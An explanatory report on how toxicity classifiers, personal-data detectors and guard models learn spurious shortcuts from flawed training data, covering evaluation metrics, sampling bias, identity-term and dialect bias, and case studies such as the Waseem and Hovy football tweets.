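# Toxicity and personal-data detection: flawed training data and what safety classifiers learn from it

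## How safety classifiers learn from labelled text

A safety classifier is a model that labels text as safe or unsafe, or marks personal data in it. Websites use them to hold back abusive comments, companies use them to remove names and account numbers from documents, and AI developers use them to clean training data and screen messages between chatbots and their users. Most classifiers learn from a large set of texts labelled by people or other models. Training adjusts the classifier until its output agrees with the labels. Collecting, writing and labelling the texts can introduce patterns that correlate with a label but are not the reason for it, and a classifier can learn these patterns instead of what makes text harmful or private.

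### Four kinds of system

A toxicity classifier takes a short text, such as a reader's comment, and returns a score. Toxicity loosely means abusive, hateful or otherwise harmful language, but each dataset defines it differently. The best-known classifier is Perspective API, which Jigsaw, a Google subsidiary, has offered free since 2017. It scores toxicity from 0 to 1 and gives separate scores for attributes such as threat, insult and profanity. Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API*, report that it handled 500 million requests a day at its peak and that publishers including the New York Times built it into their comment systems. By their count, researchers tested it as a detector in 83 papers, measured online discourse with it in 50, used it to remove toxic text from language models' training data in 29, and evaluated language models with it in 61. The service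 stays active until 31 December 2026, according to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*.

Personally identifiable information, or PII, is information that can identify a particular person, such as a name, an address or an account number. A PII detector finds the stretches of text, called spans, that contain such information and assigns each one a category. Privacy Filter, a small model that OpenAI (2026) released in April, has eight categories, including private addresses, private phone numbers and secrets such as passwords. The surrounding software then masks the span, deletes it or sends it to a person for review. Companies can run a detector on support transcripts and logs before storing them, or on a corpus before training a model on it. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) lists reducing personal information as one purpose of filtering the model's training data.

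Guard models are language models fine-tuned (trained further on a narrow task) to label the messages going into and out of a chatbot. Qwen Team's *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) describes a typical one, trained on more than 1.19 million examples. It takes in instructions, a safety policy with a list of categories, and the conversation. It then outputs a verdict of safe, controversial or unsafe, along with the category of harm. For a chatbot's reply, it also labels whether the reply is a refusal. Some guards work while the chatbot is still writing. *HaloGuard 2.0* (Lenin, Sangameswaran and S, 2026) presents one that gives a probability of harm after every token (a word or piece of a word), so that an application can cut a reply off midway.

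An LLM judge is a general language model, with no special training for the job, that is prompted to rate a text, or compare two texts, for safety. Its main use is grading other models. OpenAI, for example, reports in the GPT-5 system card that it used language models to check whether the new model's outputs broke the relevant policy. General models also produce training labels. Qwen Team trained its guard on labels that several Qwen models had voted on, so the distinction between judges and guards is not sharp. Their uses also overlap. *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World* (2022), which describes OpenAI's moderation classifier, lists screening inputs and outputs, filtering datasets and evaluating models as uses for one kind of classifier.

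### What training rewards

For each text in the training set, the model outputs a probability *p* that the text is unsafe. A formula called the loss compares *p* with the label and gives a penalty. The loss is usually cross-entropy, where the penalty is −log *p* if the label is "unsafe" and −log(1 − *p*) if it is "safe". A model that gives every text a probability of 0.5 gets a penalty of 0.69 (the natural logarithm of 2) on each one, which is where training of the HaloGuard model began. For an unsafe text, the penalty is 0.11 if *p* is 0.9 and 2.30 if *p* is 0.1. After each batch of texts, the training procedure adjusts the model's internal numbers slightly to lower the average penalty.

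A classifier can lower the penalty by using any feature of a text that helps predict the label, even one a human reader would consider irrelevant. This is because nothing in the formula refers to abuse or privacy.

Suppose a team needs 1,000 toxic comments and 1,000 harmless ones. It takes the toxic ones from a football forum, where abuse is easy to find, and the harmless ones from a cooking site. Every label is correct, but "referee" and "penalty" appear almost only in the toxic half, so a model can reach a low loss by treating football vocabulary as the sign of toxicity. That vocabulary is a dataset artefact, a pattern that predicts the label because of how someone made the dataset. If the trained model relies on it, it is also a shortcut. The team's usual test will miss the problem because the test comments come from the same two sites, where the shortcut also works. When a newspaper installs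 the classifier, it flags mild remarks about the referee on the sports pages and misses insults under the recipes. This difference between the newspaper's comments and the training data is called distribution shift. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) defines shortcuts similarly, as decision rules that do well on standard benchmarks but fail to carry over to harder conditions such as real use.

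*UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) formally defines an artefact as an attribute *a* and a label *y* for which P(*Y* = *y* | *A* = *a*) ≠ P(*Y* = *y*), meaning that the label is more or less common among texts with the attribute than in the whole dataset. In the example, half of all comments are toxic, but nearly all comments containing "referee" are. The formula alone is too broad, because a slur also satisfies it, and a slur should raise the probability of toxicity. "Referee" is an artefact because of the reason behind its correlation with toxicity, which cannot be determined from the counts.

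A model also may not learn to rely on an artefact in its training data. Ravuru and Srivastava edited texts to remove a suspect pattern while keeping the meaning, then checked whether the model's prediction changed. On a dataset about whether one sentence follows from another, the text model BERT relied on nine of ten suspect patterns and the similar RoBERTa on six. On a sentiment task, neither the patterns nor the edits revealed any reliance.

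Developers sometimes write training data to prevent classifiers from learning shortcuts. Qwen Team paired unsafe prompts with similarly worded safe ones, such as "How to make a bomb" and "How to make a cake", so that the word "make" doesn't predict the label. But a model could still classify both prompts correctly by flagging any prompt that contains "bomb". LLM judges have no safety dataset of their own, but they may learn such cues from their general training. For instance, *Safer or Luckier?* (2025) tests judges on text with added apologies, because chatbots often apologise when they refuse an unsafe request.

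### From tokens to spans

In PII detection, a text can hold several items or none, and the detector has to find where each begins and ends. Privacy Filter therefore labels every token. Each of the eight categories has four labels: one each for the beginning, inside and end of a span, and one for a span of a single token. Another label marks background, for a total of 33. In "Ben Morgan lives at 12 3rd St.", if each word counts as a token, "Ben" should get the label for the beginning of a person's name and "Morgan" the label for its end. The tokens "lives" and "at" are background, and "12", "3rd" and "St." are the beginning, inside and end of an address.

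Picking the highest-scoring label for each token separately can produce an invalid sequence, such as an address that ends without having begun. So a second step, the Viterbi algorithm, searches for the highest-scoring valid sequence of labels for the whole text, and the software then joins the labelled tokens into spans. Users can adjust the algorithm to start spans more readily, which catches more personal data but also masks more text that isn't personal data.

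### Counting the errors

Suppose that a platform receives 10,000 messages, of which 1% are toxic, and that its classifier produces these results:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Harmless | 495 | 9,405 | 9,900 |
| Total | 585 | 9,415 | 10,000 |

Recall is the share of true cases that the classifier flags, here 90 of 100, or 90%. The false positive rate is the share of harmless texts that it wrongly flags, here 495 of 9,900, or 5%. Precision is the share of flags that are right, here 90 of 585, or about 15%. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision *P* and recall *R*, 2*PR*/(*P* + *R*). It is 0.26 here because a harmonic mean stays near the lower of its two numbers.

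Accuracy, the share of all messages classified correctly, is 95%, but a program that flagged nothing would reach 99%. *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act* (2023) describes a filter built on ten keywords that had an accuracy of nearly 95% on 1.7 million real comments, 5.9% of them toxic, but found only a third of the toxic ones.

Personal-data detectors can be scored by token or by whole span. If a detector marks "Ben" but misses "Morgan" in the name "Ben Morgan", it is half right when scored by token and wrong when scored by span. On a collection of passwords and keys in program code, Privacy Filter's F1 was 0.84 by token and 0.62 by span.

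The precision is only 15% because toxic messages are rare. On a test set of 5,000 toxic and 5,000 harmless messages, the same recall and false positive rate would give 4,500 correct flags and 250 wrong ones, for a precision of 95% and an F1 of 0.92. AUC, another common measure, does not depend on how rare toxic messages are. It is the chance that a classifier scores a random unsafe text above a random safe one, so 1 is a perfect ordering and 0.5 is guessing. It covers every threshold a platform might choose, but a high AUC does not guarantee that most flags will be correct. *Prevalence Determines Precision* (2026) draws the same contrast between precision and the curve from which AUC is computed.

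Real traffic is much more like the table than the balanced test set. *Handling Bias in Toxic Speech Detection*, by Garg, Masud and colleagues (2022), puts harmful posts at no more than 3% of tweets. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) estimates that 99.9534% of that model's outputs comply with the company's harassment policy, so fewer than five in 10,000 break it. Lenin and colleagues tested their finished guard on six English benchmarks, in which between 17% and 57% of responses are unsafe. It had a recall of 80.5%, a false positive rate of 14.3% and a precision of 84%. If 1% of responses were unsafe, and the recall and false positive rate stayed the same, precision would be about 5%. The real figure would probably be higher, because benchmarks contain an unusual number of harmless texts on dangerous subjects, but the benchmark scores don't show how much higher.

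Scores have the same problem. Hartmann and colleagues note that Jigsaw normalised Perspective's scores against a set that was half toxic. Even if exactly nine in ten comments scoring 0.9 were toxic in that set, only about one in twelve comments with that score would be toxic where 1% of all comments are toxic.

Rarity is also why a small bias in false positives matters. In the table, each further percentage point on the false positive rate adds 99 wrong flags, which is more than the total number of correct flags. An artefact may raise the rate for only one kind of message. Suppose 1,000 of the harmless messages contain an identity term, which is a word that names a social group, such as "Muslim" or "gay". If the classifier flags 10% of these messages instead of 5%, the people who wrote them get 100 wrongful flags instead of 50. Overall precision falls only from 15.4% to 14.2%, which hardly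 anyone would notice.

### Wrong labels, unrepresentative texts and artefacts

When a classifier makes mistakes, people tend to blame "bad data", which can mean any of three faults with different remedies.

A label is wrong when it does not fit the text under the dataset's own rules. Test sets also contain wrong labels, which distort measurements of a model's performance. Lenin and colleagues reviewed 3,107 benchmark errors of an intermediate version of their guard and attributed 66.6% to the model, 19.4% to wrong labels and 18.1% to a difference between the benchmark's policy and their own (some errors had two causes). *GLiGuard* (2026), which describes another guard model, attributes a notable portion of that model's apparent false positives to debatable labels. Both teams were judging their own model's mistakes, so these shares may be generous to the models. OpenAI had a second model review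 spans that Privacy Filter had marked and a benchmark had not, and human reviewers agreed with all 100 of the decisions they checked. The benchmark had missed about 10,000 pieces of personal data, and setting these aside raised token precision from 0.940 to 0.968. For spans that the benchmark labelled and Privacy Filter missed, agreement with human reviewers was only 85%, and OpenAI made no corrections there.

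Training texts can be unrepresentative even if every label is right. *HateDay* (2024), which uses a representative sample of one day's tweets, found that the targets of hate studied in academic research differ from those in real posts, and that political hate is among the kinds researchers neglect. Detection was better where the two matched more closely. Unrepresentative training data contains too few examples of some kinds of attack, even if none of the examples are misleading. Similarly, OpenAI warns that Privacy Filter may miss names that are rare in its training data.

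Training data can contain an artefact even when the texts are ordinary and correctly labelled. The first version of HaloGuard 2.0 learned from 478,532 chatbot responses. Of the 144,721 unsafe ones, all but 3,122 were harmful from the first token, as is natural when a model complies with a harmful request. Lenin and colleagues argue that a guard trained on such data can keep its loss low by judging the user's prompt and ignoring the response. They tested this with 332 prompts, each paired with one response that turns harmful midway and one that stays safe. The guard correctly flagged only the harmful response in 13.9% of the pairs, both responses in 45.8% and neither in 40.4%. It never flagged only the safe response, an error that a guard judging the responses would be expected to make occasionally. In the harmful responses, its first flag typically came 40 tokens before the harm began. The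 benchmarks, on which it averaged an F1 of 0.73, could not have revealed these problems.

Artefacts often come from the other two faults. Garg and colleagues attribute misleading links between words and labels to how people sample and label texts. Random labelling mistakes mostly blur the patterns in a dataset, but if annotators regularly mark one dialect as rude, the dialect starts to predict the label. Relabelling would help in that case, but not with the football forum, where the labels were already right. Adding another thousand toxic comments from the same forum wouldn't help either.

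## How toxic text is collected and which words become suspect

Random posts contain very little abuse, so paying people to label them is an expensive way to collect examples. *HateDay* sampled 20,000 random tweets for each of eight languages and four countries, and three annotators labelled every tweet. On average 0.7% were hateful, or about 140 in each 20,000. For Kenya the share was 0.2%, so 60,000 individual judgements turned up around 40 hateful tweets. At the average rate, a team that wanted 5,000 hateful tweets would have to label roughly 700,000.

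Vidgen and Derczynski (2020), in *Directions in abusive language training data, a systematic review*, examined 63 public datasets and found that on average 36.7% of the content was abusive. They estimated that the share in real online communities is probably less than 1%. Most collectors searched for abuse where they expected to find it, which also brings in harmless words, topics and writing habits that occur there.

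### Where collectors look instead

Wang, Caines and Hutchings (2025), in *Web(er) of Hate*, reviewed 135 datasets of hateful or abusive text. The collectors searched for keywords or hashtags for 73 of them, went to pages or forums where they expected hostility for 26, and gathered the posts of particular users for 25. Seven datasets relied on an existing model's scores. Many collectors combined several methods.

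A keyword search returns only posts that contain a listed word. Annotators therefore never see hate phrased in other words, as *An Information Retrieval Approach to Building Datasets for Hate Speech Detection* (2021) points out. The search also misses misspellings of the listed words. Like any other way of choosing posts by topic, it brings in whatever subjects surround those words. In *Detection of Abusive Language*, Wiegand, Ruppenhofer and Kleinbauer (2019) describe a 2012 dataset in which "CBS" and "Hollywood" were among the words that best predicted abuse. The posts repeated the prejudice that Jews control the American media. Almost 80% of the dataset's 256 mentions of "Jew" were in abusive posts.

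When toxic text is collected from hostile pages and forums, the people and subjects discussed there become associated with abuse in the data. In a set of Facebook posts from pages on contentious topics, Wiegand and colleagues found that common Arabic first names such as Azan and Nahid correlated strongly with abuse. Vidgen and Derczynski note that collectors have sampled far-right communities more than far-left ones, so classifiers may learn to treat a right-wing style of writing as part of hate. Collecting text over only a few days can similarly link words from that period's news to abuse.

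When collectors gather posts from known abusers, the toxic label becomes tied to how those people write. If an existing model picks the posts, abuse that it misses doesn't get into the new dataset, so a classifier trained on that dataset will probably miss it too.

Boosted random sampling is a milder method, in which the collector starts with a random sample and adds posts that are more likely to be abusive. In a set of 312,737 Wikipedia comments that Jigsaw later used in a public Kaggle competition, the added comments came from users blocked for personal attacks. Only 9.6% of the set is abusive. Garg and colleagues describe a variant in which the team labels the random sample first, then searches for keywords and user names found in it.

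*HateDay* also tested public detectors on random tweets, using average precision, the area under a curve of precision against recall. Across models, languages and countries, average precision was 40% on academic datasets and 9.4% on the random tweets. For Perspective in English, it fell from 58.9% to 10.1%. Some of that drop would happen without any artefacts, because average precision is lower where hate is rarer. Another part comes from detectors confusing merely offensive posts with hateful ones. On average, offensive tweets made up about a third of the 50 highest-scoring tweets in each set.

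### Scoring words by their link to a label

To find suspect words, researchers count how often each word occurs with each label. The usual score is pointwise mutual information, or PMI. For a word *w* and a label *c* it is

PMI(*w*, *c*) = log [ *p*(*w*, *c*) / ( *p*(*w*) × *p*(*c*) ) ]

Here *p*(*w*, *c*) is the share of all texts that contain the word and have the label, *p*(*w*) is the share that contain the word, and *p*(*c*) is the share that have the label. If the word and the label had nothing to do with each other, the fraction would be 1 and the PMI 0. Local mutual information, or LMI, weights this by how often the two occur together:

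LMI(*w*, *c*) = *p*(*w*, *c*) × PMI(*w*, *c*)

Take 1,000 prompts, half of them safe, of the kind that developers use to train guard models (which can also come to treat single words as suspect). With natural logarithms, three words might score as follows for the label "safe":

| Prompts with the word | Of these, safe | PMI | LMI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 180 | 0.59 | 0.11 |
| 4 | 4 | 0.69 | 0.003 |
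| 800 | 440 | 0.10 | 0.04 |

For the word in 200 prompts, the fraction is 0.18 / (0.2 × 0.5) = 1.8, and its logarithm is 0.59. The word in four prompts has a higher PMI, but four prompts would all be safe by chance one time in 16, and a real vocabulary has thousands of words that rare. The 200-prompt word has a much higher LMI. This ranking is closer to what training rewards, since a model that relies on that word can lower its penalty on 200 prompts instead of four. But LMI also tends to be higher for very common words. The word in 800 prompts is safe only 55% of the time, yet its LMI is fifteen times that of the rare word.

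As with the formula in *UNMASK*, neither score can separate an artefact from a slur.

### The football tweets

Waseem and Hovy (2016), in *Hateful Symbols or Hateful People?*, published more than 16,000 tweets that were labelled as racist, sexist or neither using criteria drawn from critical race theory. They had searched for words likely to occur alongside abuse. Many of the tweets they found were about women in sport, particularly whether women should commentate on football, and many of those were sexist. By 2019 their dataset was by far the most used for abuse detection.

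Wiegand and colleagues noticed that classifiers did suspiciously well on Waseem and Hovy's tweets. Abuse is usually easier to detect when it contains abusive words, but only 44% of the abusive tweets contained a word from a lexicon of such words, compared with 77% of the abusive Kaggle comments. A simple classifier called FastText still had an F1 of 0.81 on the tweets (here the average of the F1 for abusive texts and the F1 for harmless ones), compared with 0.88 on the Kaggle comments. On two other datasets chosen by topic, where abuse was also often implicit, its F1 was 0.70 and 0.72.

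A ranking of words by PMI suggested why. The four words most strongly tied to abuse were "commentator", "comedian", "football" and "announcer", and "sport" was eighth. Wiegand and colleagues ranked words the same way for another set of tweets, which Founta and colleagues had collected in 2018 by boosted random sampling. The top ten there were all swear words, insults and slurs. Both sets came from Twitter, so the platform can't explain the difference.

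The researchers then trained FastText on the Waseem and Hovy data and ran it on 500 new random tweets that mentioned football or sport. It flagged 70% of them. The researchers read the tweets and found that at most 5% were abusive, so no more than 25 of the roughly 350 flags could have been right. This is good evidence that the model learned a shortcut, and not only that the data contains an artefact, because the model applied the pattern to tweets where it no longer holds.

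Within the original dataset, removing words had a smaller effect. F1 fell from 0.805 to 0.763 without the 17 words that Waseem and Hovy had used as search terms, and to 0.747 without 25 topic words such as "announcer". The search terms mattered because they had brought in different proportions of abuse. The hashtag "WomenAgainstFeminism" was associated with abusive tweets, and "gamergate" with harmless ones. The six-point drop from removing 25 words is notable, but the classifier could clearly still use other features.

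Classifiers trained on this dataset may have learned to recognize who wrote the tweets. A single account had written 99% of the racist tweets, and two others more than 70% of the sexist ones. By Wiegand and colleagues' counts, these three accounts wrote about 4,200 of the roughly 5,700 abusive tweets. A classifier that never sees a user name can still learn an author's favourite topics and phrases. Two research groups had given their classifiers information about each tweet's author and reported good results, but had tested this only on this dataset. *Hate Speech Detection is Not as Easy as You May Think* later re-evaluated two published methods. Their F1 dropped from over 0.9 to below 0.8, and to below 0.5 on other datasets. The paper attributes these drops to bias in the original dataset, particularly the fact that a few users wrote most of its hateful tweets.

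Wiegand and colleagues also tested each classifier on the other datasets. The one trained on the Waseem and Hovy tweets scored between 0.53 and 0.62 on the other five. Those trained on the Kaggle comments and the Founta tweets scored about 0.85 on each other's texts. Differences in what counts as abuse probably explain some of the drop in scores. Kiritchenko, Nejadgholi and Fraser (2020), in *Confronting Abusive Language Online*, note that some of Waseem and Hovy's hateful tweets would not be hate speech under other teams' definitions. Wiegand and colleagues reduced this problem, but did not remove it, by merging all the categories into "abusive" and "not abusive".

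Comparing datasets in this way is also difficult because they differ in where the text came from as well as in how it was sampled. To separate the two, Razo and Kübler (2020), in *Investigating Sampling Bias in Abusive Language Detection*, drew samples of 20,000 posts from each of two collections, the Kaggle comments and a larger Jigsaw collection from the commenting platform Civil Comments. They drew some samples at random and others by topic words such as "immigration" and "feminism". Sampling by topic lowered the F1 for abusive posts from 0.66 to 0.52 in the Kaggle comments and from 0.34 to 0.29 in the larger collection. The gap between the two collections' random samples was much larger than either drop, and Razo and Kübler concluded that the source of the text can matter more than the sampling method.

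That correction to the ranking of datasets is fair, but it doesn't affect the football test, which compared no datasets. One of Razo and Kübler's own results also fits with topic bias. When they used only posts mentioning "Trump", F1 rose to 0.39, higher than for the random sample. A narrow topic may give a classifier more reliable cues, although these samples also contained more abuse to learn from.

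Waseem and Hovy released their dataset as tweet IDs and labels, so every new user has to download the texts again. Vidgen and Derczynski report that many of the tweets are gone. They warn that platforms remove abusive tweets faster than harmless ones, and blatant abuse faster than subtle abuse, which changes both the balance of the labels and the kind of abuse that is left. Two papers that report results on this dataset may well have used different tweets.

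### Identity terms in Wikipedia comments

Jigsaw had a similar problem with its early models, which gave high toxicity scores to sentences such as "I am a gay man". Dixon, Li and colleagues (2017), in *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification*, traced this to the training data, 127,820 comments from the pages where Wikipedia's editors discuss articles. Annotators had marked a comment as toxic if it was rude, disrespectful or unreasonable enough to make someone likely to leave the discussion. The word "gay" appeared in 3% of toxic comments but only 0.5% of all comments, a PMI of 1.79 with the toxic label. If about 9.6% of the training comments were toxic, as in the team's test set, then nearly six in ten comments containing "gay" were toxic.

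The imbalance varied by group. "Queer" was five times as common in toxic comments as overall, and "homosexual" was four times as common. "Muslim" was twice as common, "feminist" equally common, and "heterosexual" slightly rarer. This imbalance could have arisen even if every comment was labeled correctly, because people on Wikipedia did use "gay" as an insult and the dataset had too few comments that used it in other ways.

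Dixon and colleagues therefore took a list of 51 identity terms and, for those with the worst imbalance, added enough non-toxic examples to bring the share of toxic ones down to that of the whole dataset. They did this separately for texts of different lengths, because toxic comments tend to be short and their model, a convolutional neural network, was sensitive to length. The new text came from Wikipedia articles, which they assumed to be non-toxic. They had 1,000 of these texts labelled as a check, and 99.5% were non-toxic. They added 4,620 texts, equal to 3.6% of the original data.

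A model might improve just from having more data, so they also trained a control model with 4,620 random texts from Wikipedia articles added, and trained each version ten times. One test set contained 31,866 ordinary comments. The other had 77,000 sentences, half of them toxic, built from templates that repeat the same phrase with different identity terms ("I am a … person, ask me anything", "I hate all …").

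One measure of bias adds up the absolute differences between each term's false positive rate and the rate for all the template sentences together: Σ |FPR − FPRₜ|. The sum is zero if the false positive rate is the same for every term. A second measure does the same for false negatives. A third, pinned AUC, is calculated on sentences about one group mixed with an equal number from the whole set. The mixing is necessary because the AUC within a group can be excellent even if every sentence about that group scores too high.

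| | Original data | Random text added | Harmless identity examples added |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUC, ordinary comments | 0.960 | 0.957 | 0.959 |
| AUC, template sentences | 0.952 | 0.946 | 0.960 |
| Differences in false positive rate | 74.13 | 77.72 | 52.94 |
| Differences in false negative rate | 36.73 | 36.91 | 30.73 |
| Differences in pinned AUC | 6.37 | 6.84 | 4.07 |

The false positive sum covers 51 terms with rates between 0 and 1, so it could not exceed 51 for a single model. The published totals are higher, so they probably add up all ten training runs. The useful figure is the relative change, a 29% drop in the differences in false positive rate, with almost no loss in performance on ordinary comments. The random text made the differences slightly larger.

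This is stronger evidence than a correlation between words and errors, because Dixon and colleagues changed the word counts and the model's behaviour changed with them. However, most of the differences remained, and the added text may have been part of the reason. An article about gay rights doesn't read like a comment, so a network could learn that encyclopaedia prose is harmless without learning much about "gay" in an argument between editors. The templates also tested only short, artificial sentences, with identity terms the team had chosen.

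*Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification* (Borkan, Dixon and colleagues, 2019) addressed some of these problems by introducing a large test set of real comments, labelled for the identities they refer to, and measures that don't depend on a chosen threshold. Kiritchenko and colleagues cite a study that disputed 10–15% of the labels it examined in the Kaggle version of the Wikipedia comments.

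### Sorting the suspect words

In their work on football, Wiegand and colleagues worried about classifiers failing on new data, while Dixon and colleagues, who studied identity terms, worried about unfairness to particular groups. Ramponi and Tonelli (2022) studied both problems in *Features or Spurious Artifacts?*. They used four English datasets, from Reddit, Twitter, the lightly moderated network Gab and the white supremacist forum Stormfront. In each, between 5% and 12% of posts were hateful. They chose datasets whose collectors had avoided searching by keyword or user, which should have kept topic and author bias low.

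Ramponi and Tonelli removed 10,911 duplicates from the Twitter dataset by Founta and colleagues, which had looked clean in 2019. Some tweets had more than 100 copies. Duplicates inflate the counts of the words they contain, and the same tweet can end up in both the training and the test data. Even after this cleaning, "RT" (the mark of a retweet), the placeholder for a user name and "Trump" were among the ten tokens most closely tied to hate in the Twitter data. The top tokens were mostly about religion on Gab and about race on Stormfront.

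To find tokens that predicted hate everywhere, they computed the PMI of each token on each platform, put the scores on a common scale and averaged them. Two annotators with a background in linguistics then sorted the top 200, with five example posts for each dataset token they had to judge. Their agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa (where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance), was 0.69 at first and 0.83 after they had discussed the disputed cases. The sorting produced four types of lexical artefact:

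| | About an identity | Not about an identity |
|---|---|---|
| Authentic: may really signal hate | slurs, including reclaimed ones | "stupid", "kill", "filthy" |
| Spurious: should not signal hate | "Muslim", "women", "gay" | "people", "country", "kids" |

The lists of spurious tokens contain 40 related to identities and 82 others. Many of the 82 are fragments such as "-ing" and "-es", because the tokeniser splits unusual words into pieces. The annotators thus judged that well over half of the tokens that best predicted hate were not good reasons to label a text hateful.

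Ramponi and Tonelli then trained the language model BERT on each platform and tested it on all four. In some runs they deleted one group of spurious tokens from the training text. In others they masked them, which means replacing every token in the group with the same special symbol. They measured accuracy by F1, averaged over hateful and harmless posts, and fairness by the false positive rate on posts that contain one of the spurious identity terms. These are the averages over all pairs of platforms:

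| Change to the training text | F1, same platform | False positives, same platform | F1, other platforms | False positives, other platforms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.736 | 17.4% | 0.640 | 23.6% |
| Other spurious tokens deleted | 0.727 | 18.0% | 0.639 | 25.6% |
| Other spurious tokens masked | 0.728 | 16.5% | 0.639 | 23.2% |
| Identity terms deleted | 0.720 | 13.3% | 0.626 | 17.2% |
| Identity terms masked | 0.723 | 9.1% | 0.620 | 11.8% |

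Masking the identity terms halved the false positives and lowered F1 by one to two points. The effect was largest for a model trained on Twitter and tested on Stormfront, where false positives fell from 40% to 12% and F1 from 0.68 to 0.63. Ramponi and Tonelli suggest that masking works better than deletion because when a word is deleted, the model uses the neighbouring words as clues instead. With masking, the model can associate toxicity with the mask symbol, which never appears in real posts.

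The small loss of accuracy suggests that the link between group names and hate speech may not be entirely spurious. These datasets define hate speech as an attack on a protected group or its members, so a post that names such a group is more likely to be hate speech than one that doesn't. A model that ignores the names therefore loses some useful information. Whether that loss is justified depends on who is harmed by the errors. For people who write about their own religion or sexuality, halving the wrongful flags is a large gain.

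Removing the other 82 tokens left F1 on other platforms almost unchanged and slightly increased false positives. BERT may not have relied on them much, or the surrounding words may have carried the same information. Removing just 25 topic words from the Waseem and Hovy data had lowered the score by six points, although that was with a simpler classifier tested on the same dataset.

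## Who decides what is toxic, and how one company's labels spread

How strongly "gay" or "football" predicts toxicity in a dataset depends on which texts a team collects and which of those texts people mark as toxic. People often disagree about which texts are toxic. Most classifiers need a single label for each text, so the makers of a dataset settle these disagreements before training, usually without recording them in the data.

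### From a judgement to a label

Jigsaw defines toxicity partly by whether a comment is likely to make people leave a discussion, without specifying which people. Hartmann and colleagues cite an experiment in which hiding toxic posts from social media feeds reduced the time people spent on them, so some readers evidently stay for such posts.

The instructions given to annotators can differ from the public definition of toxicity. Jigsaw's definition requires both rudeness and a likely effect on the discussion, but Hartmann and colleagues found that its annotation scheme accepted either one. If a man affectionately calls an old friend an idiot, the comment is arguably rude, but nobody leaves the discussion over it. The comment could count as toxic under the annotation scheme but not under the definition that Perspective's users read.

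Annotators' backgrounds vary just as much. *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets* (Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber, 2019) describes how five teams labelled tweets. Waseem and Hovy labelled the tweets themselves and had a gender studies student review the labels. Waseem later had feminist and anti-racism activists label tweets from the same collection. Golbeck and colleagues also did their own labelling, while Davidson's 2017 team and Founta and colleagues paid crowdworkers. Nearly half of Founta's workers were in Venezuela, and the team did not consider whether this affected the workers' judgements of English tweets.

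The choice of categories also matters. In 2017, Davidson and colleagues offered workers "offensive" as a label between hate speech and harmless text, and many chose it for tweets containing the form of the n-word that ends in "-a". African Americans typically use that form without hostility, and critics objected that it should never count as offensive because it is so common among them. Davidson and colleagues replied that this doesn't settle how to label a tweet in which a white user says it about a Black user.

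An annotator who sees only the text can't tell those cases apart. Perspective's training labels came from people who saw comments without any information about the author. Sap, Card and colleagues (2019), in *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, report that it gave "I saw his ass yesterday" a toxicity score of 95% and "I saw him yesterday" 6%, although speakers of African American English understand the two as equally harmless. Missing context can also hide harm. Sabadin, Harding and Kingston (2026), in *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical*, imagine a 13-year-old who receives the message "don't tell your mum about our chats". The sender could be an adult stranger or an older sister planning a surprise present.

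Finally, the team combines several people's answers, usually by majority vote. The 2017 team collected at least three judgements per tweet, and Founta's team collected five. If three of five annotators call a comment toxic, the vote labels it "toxic", just as a unanimous decision would. A classifier that gives the comment a probability of 0.6, the share of annotators who called it toxic, then gets a penalty of 0.51 because the label sets the target at 1.

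Majority voting can also widen a difference between groups of annotators. If 60% of one group and 20% of another would call a post toxic, five annotators from the first group will label it toxic by majority vote 68% of the time, and five from the second will do so 6% of the time. Voting has widened the gap between the groups from 40 percentage points to 62.

### Tweets in African American English

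African American English is a dialect used by many African Americans and some other people. Sap and colleagues tested whether annotators had marked it as toxic more often than other English, using 24,783 tweets from Davidson's 2017 dataset and 99,996 from Founta's. The tweets weren't labeled by dialect, so the researchers estimated it with a model by Blodgett, Green and O'Connor. That model had learned which words are typical of different groups from census data on race and 60 million tweets with known locations. The estimated probability that a tweet was in African American English had a correlation of 0.42 with the label "offensive" in the 2017 dataset and 0.35 with "abusive" in Founta's (0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one).

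They then trained a classifier on each dataset. The one trained on the 2017 data labelled as offensive 46.3% of the African American English tweets that annotators had not, compared with 9.0% for tweets in English typical of white users. The one trained on Founta's data wrongly labelled tweets as abusive at rates of 26.0% and 4.5%, respectively. It also labelled as normal 30.5% of the white-aligned tweets that annotators had marked as abusive, hateful or spam, but only 4.2% of those in African American English.

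These error rates are measured against the annotators' labels, so the gap comes on top of any bias in the labels. The 46.3% comes from tweets that Davidson's 2017 team found by searching for words from Hatebase, a crowdsourced list of hate speech terms, so it is not the rate for everyday tweets. Some of the list's most common words on Twitter are typical of African American English, and the search may have linked the dialect to the "offensive" label before anyone annotated a tweet. On a collection of 56 million tweets not selected for abuse, the 2017 classifier gave tweets in African American English an average 38.7% probability of being "offensive", compared with 18.5% for tweets in white-aligned English.

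Davidson and colleagues ran a similar test with all five datasets. They trained a simple logistic regression classifier on the words and short phrases in each dataset's tweets. They then ran the classifiers on random samples from two sets of tweets, 1.1 million by users whose language the Blodgett model rated as at least 80% black-aligned, on average, and 14.5 million by users it rated as white-aligned. The table shows how often each classifier assigned a label. The last two columns give the ratio between the groups for tweets that contain a particular word.

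| Training data and label | Black-aligned | White-aligned | Ratio | Ratio, n-word ending in "-a" | Ratio, "bitch" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waseem and Hovy: sexism | 8.3% | 4.8% | 1.72 | 1.48 | 1.02 |
| Waseem: sexism | 2.3% | 1.2% | 1.99 | 1.55 | 1.20 |
| Davidson 2017: hate | 4.9% | 1.9% | 2.57 | 0.90 | 1.15 |
| Davidson 2017: offensive | 17.3% | 6.5% | 2.65 | 1.20 | 1.00 |
| Golbeck: harassment | 3.2% | 2.3% | 1.40 | 1.10 | 1.09 |
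| Founta: hate | 11.1% | 6.1% | 1.81 | 0.98 | 2.73 |
| Founta: abusive | 17.8% | 8.0% | 2.24 | 1.30 | 0.96 |

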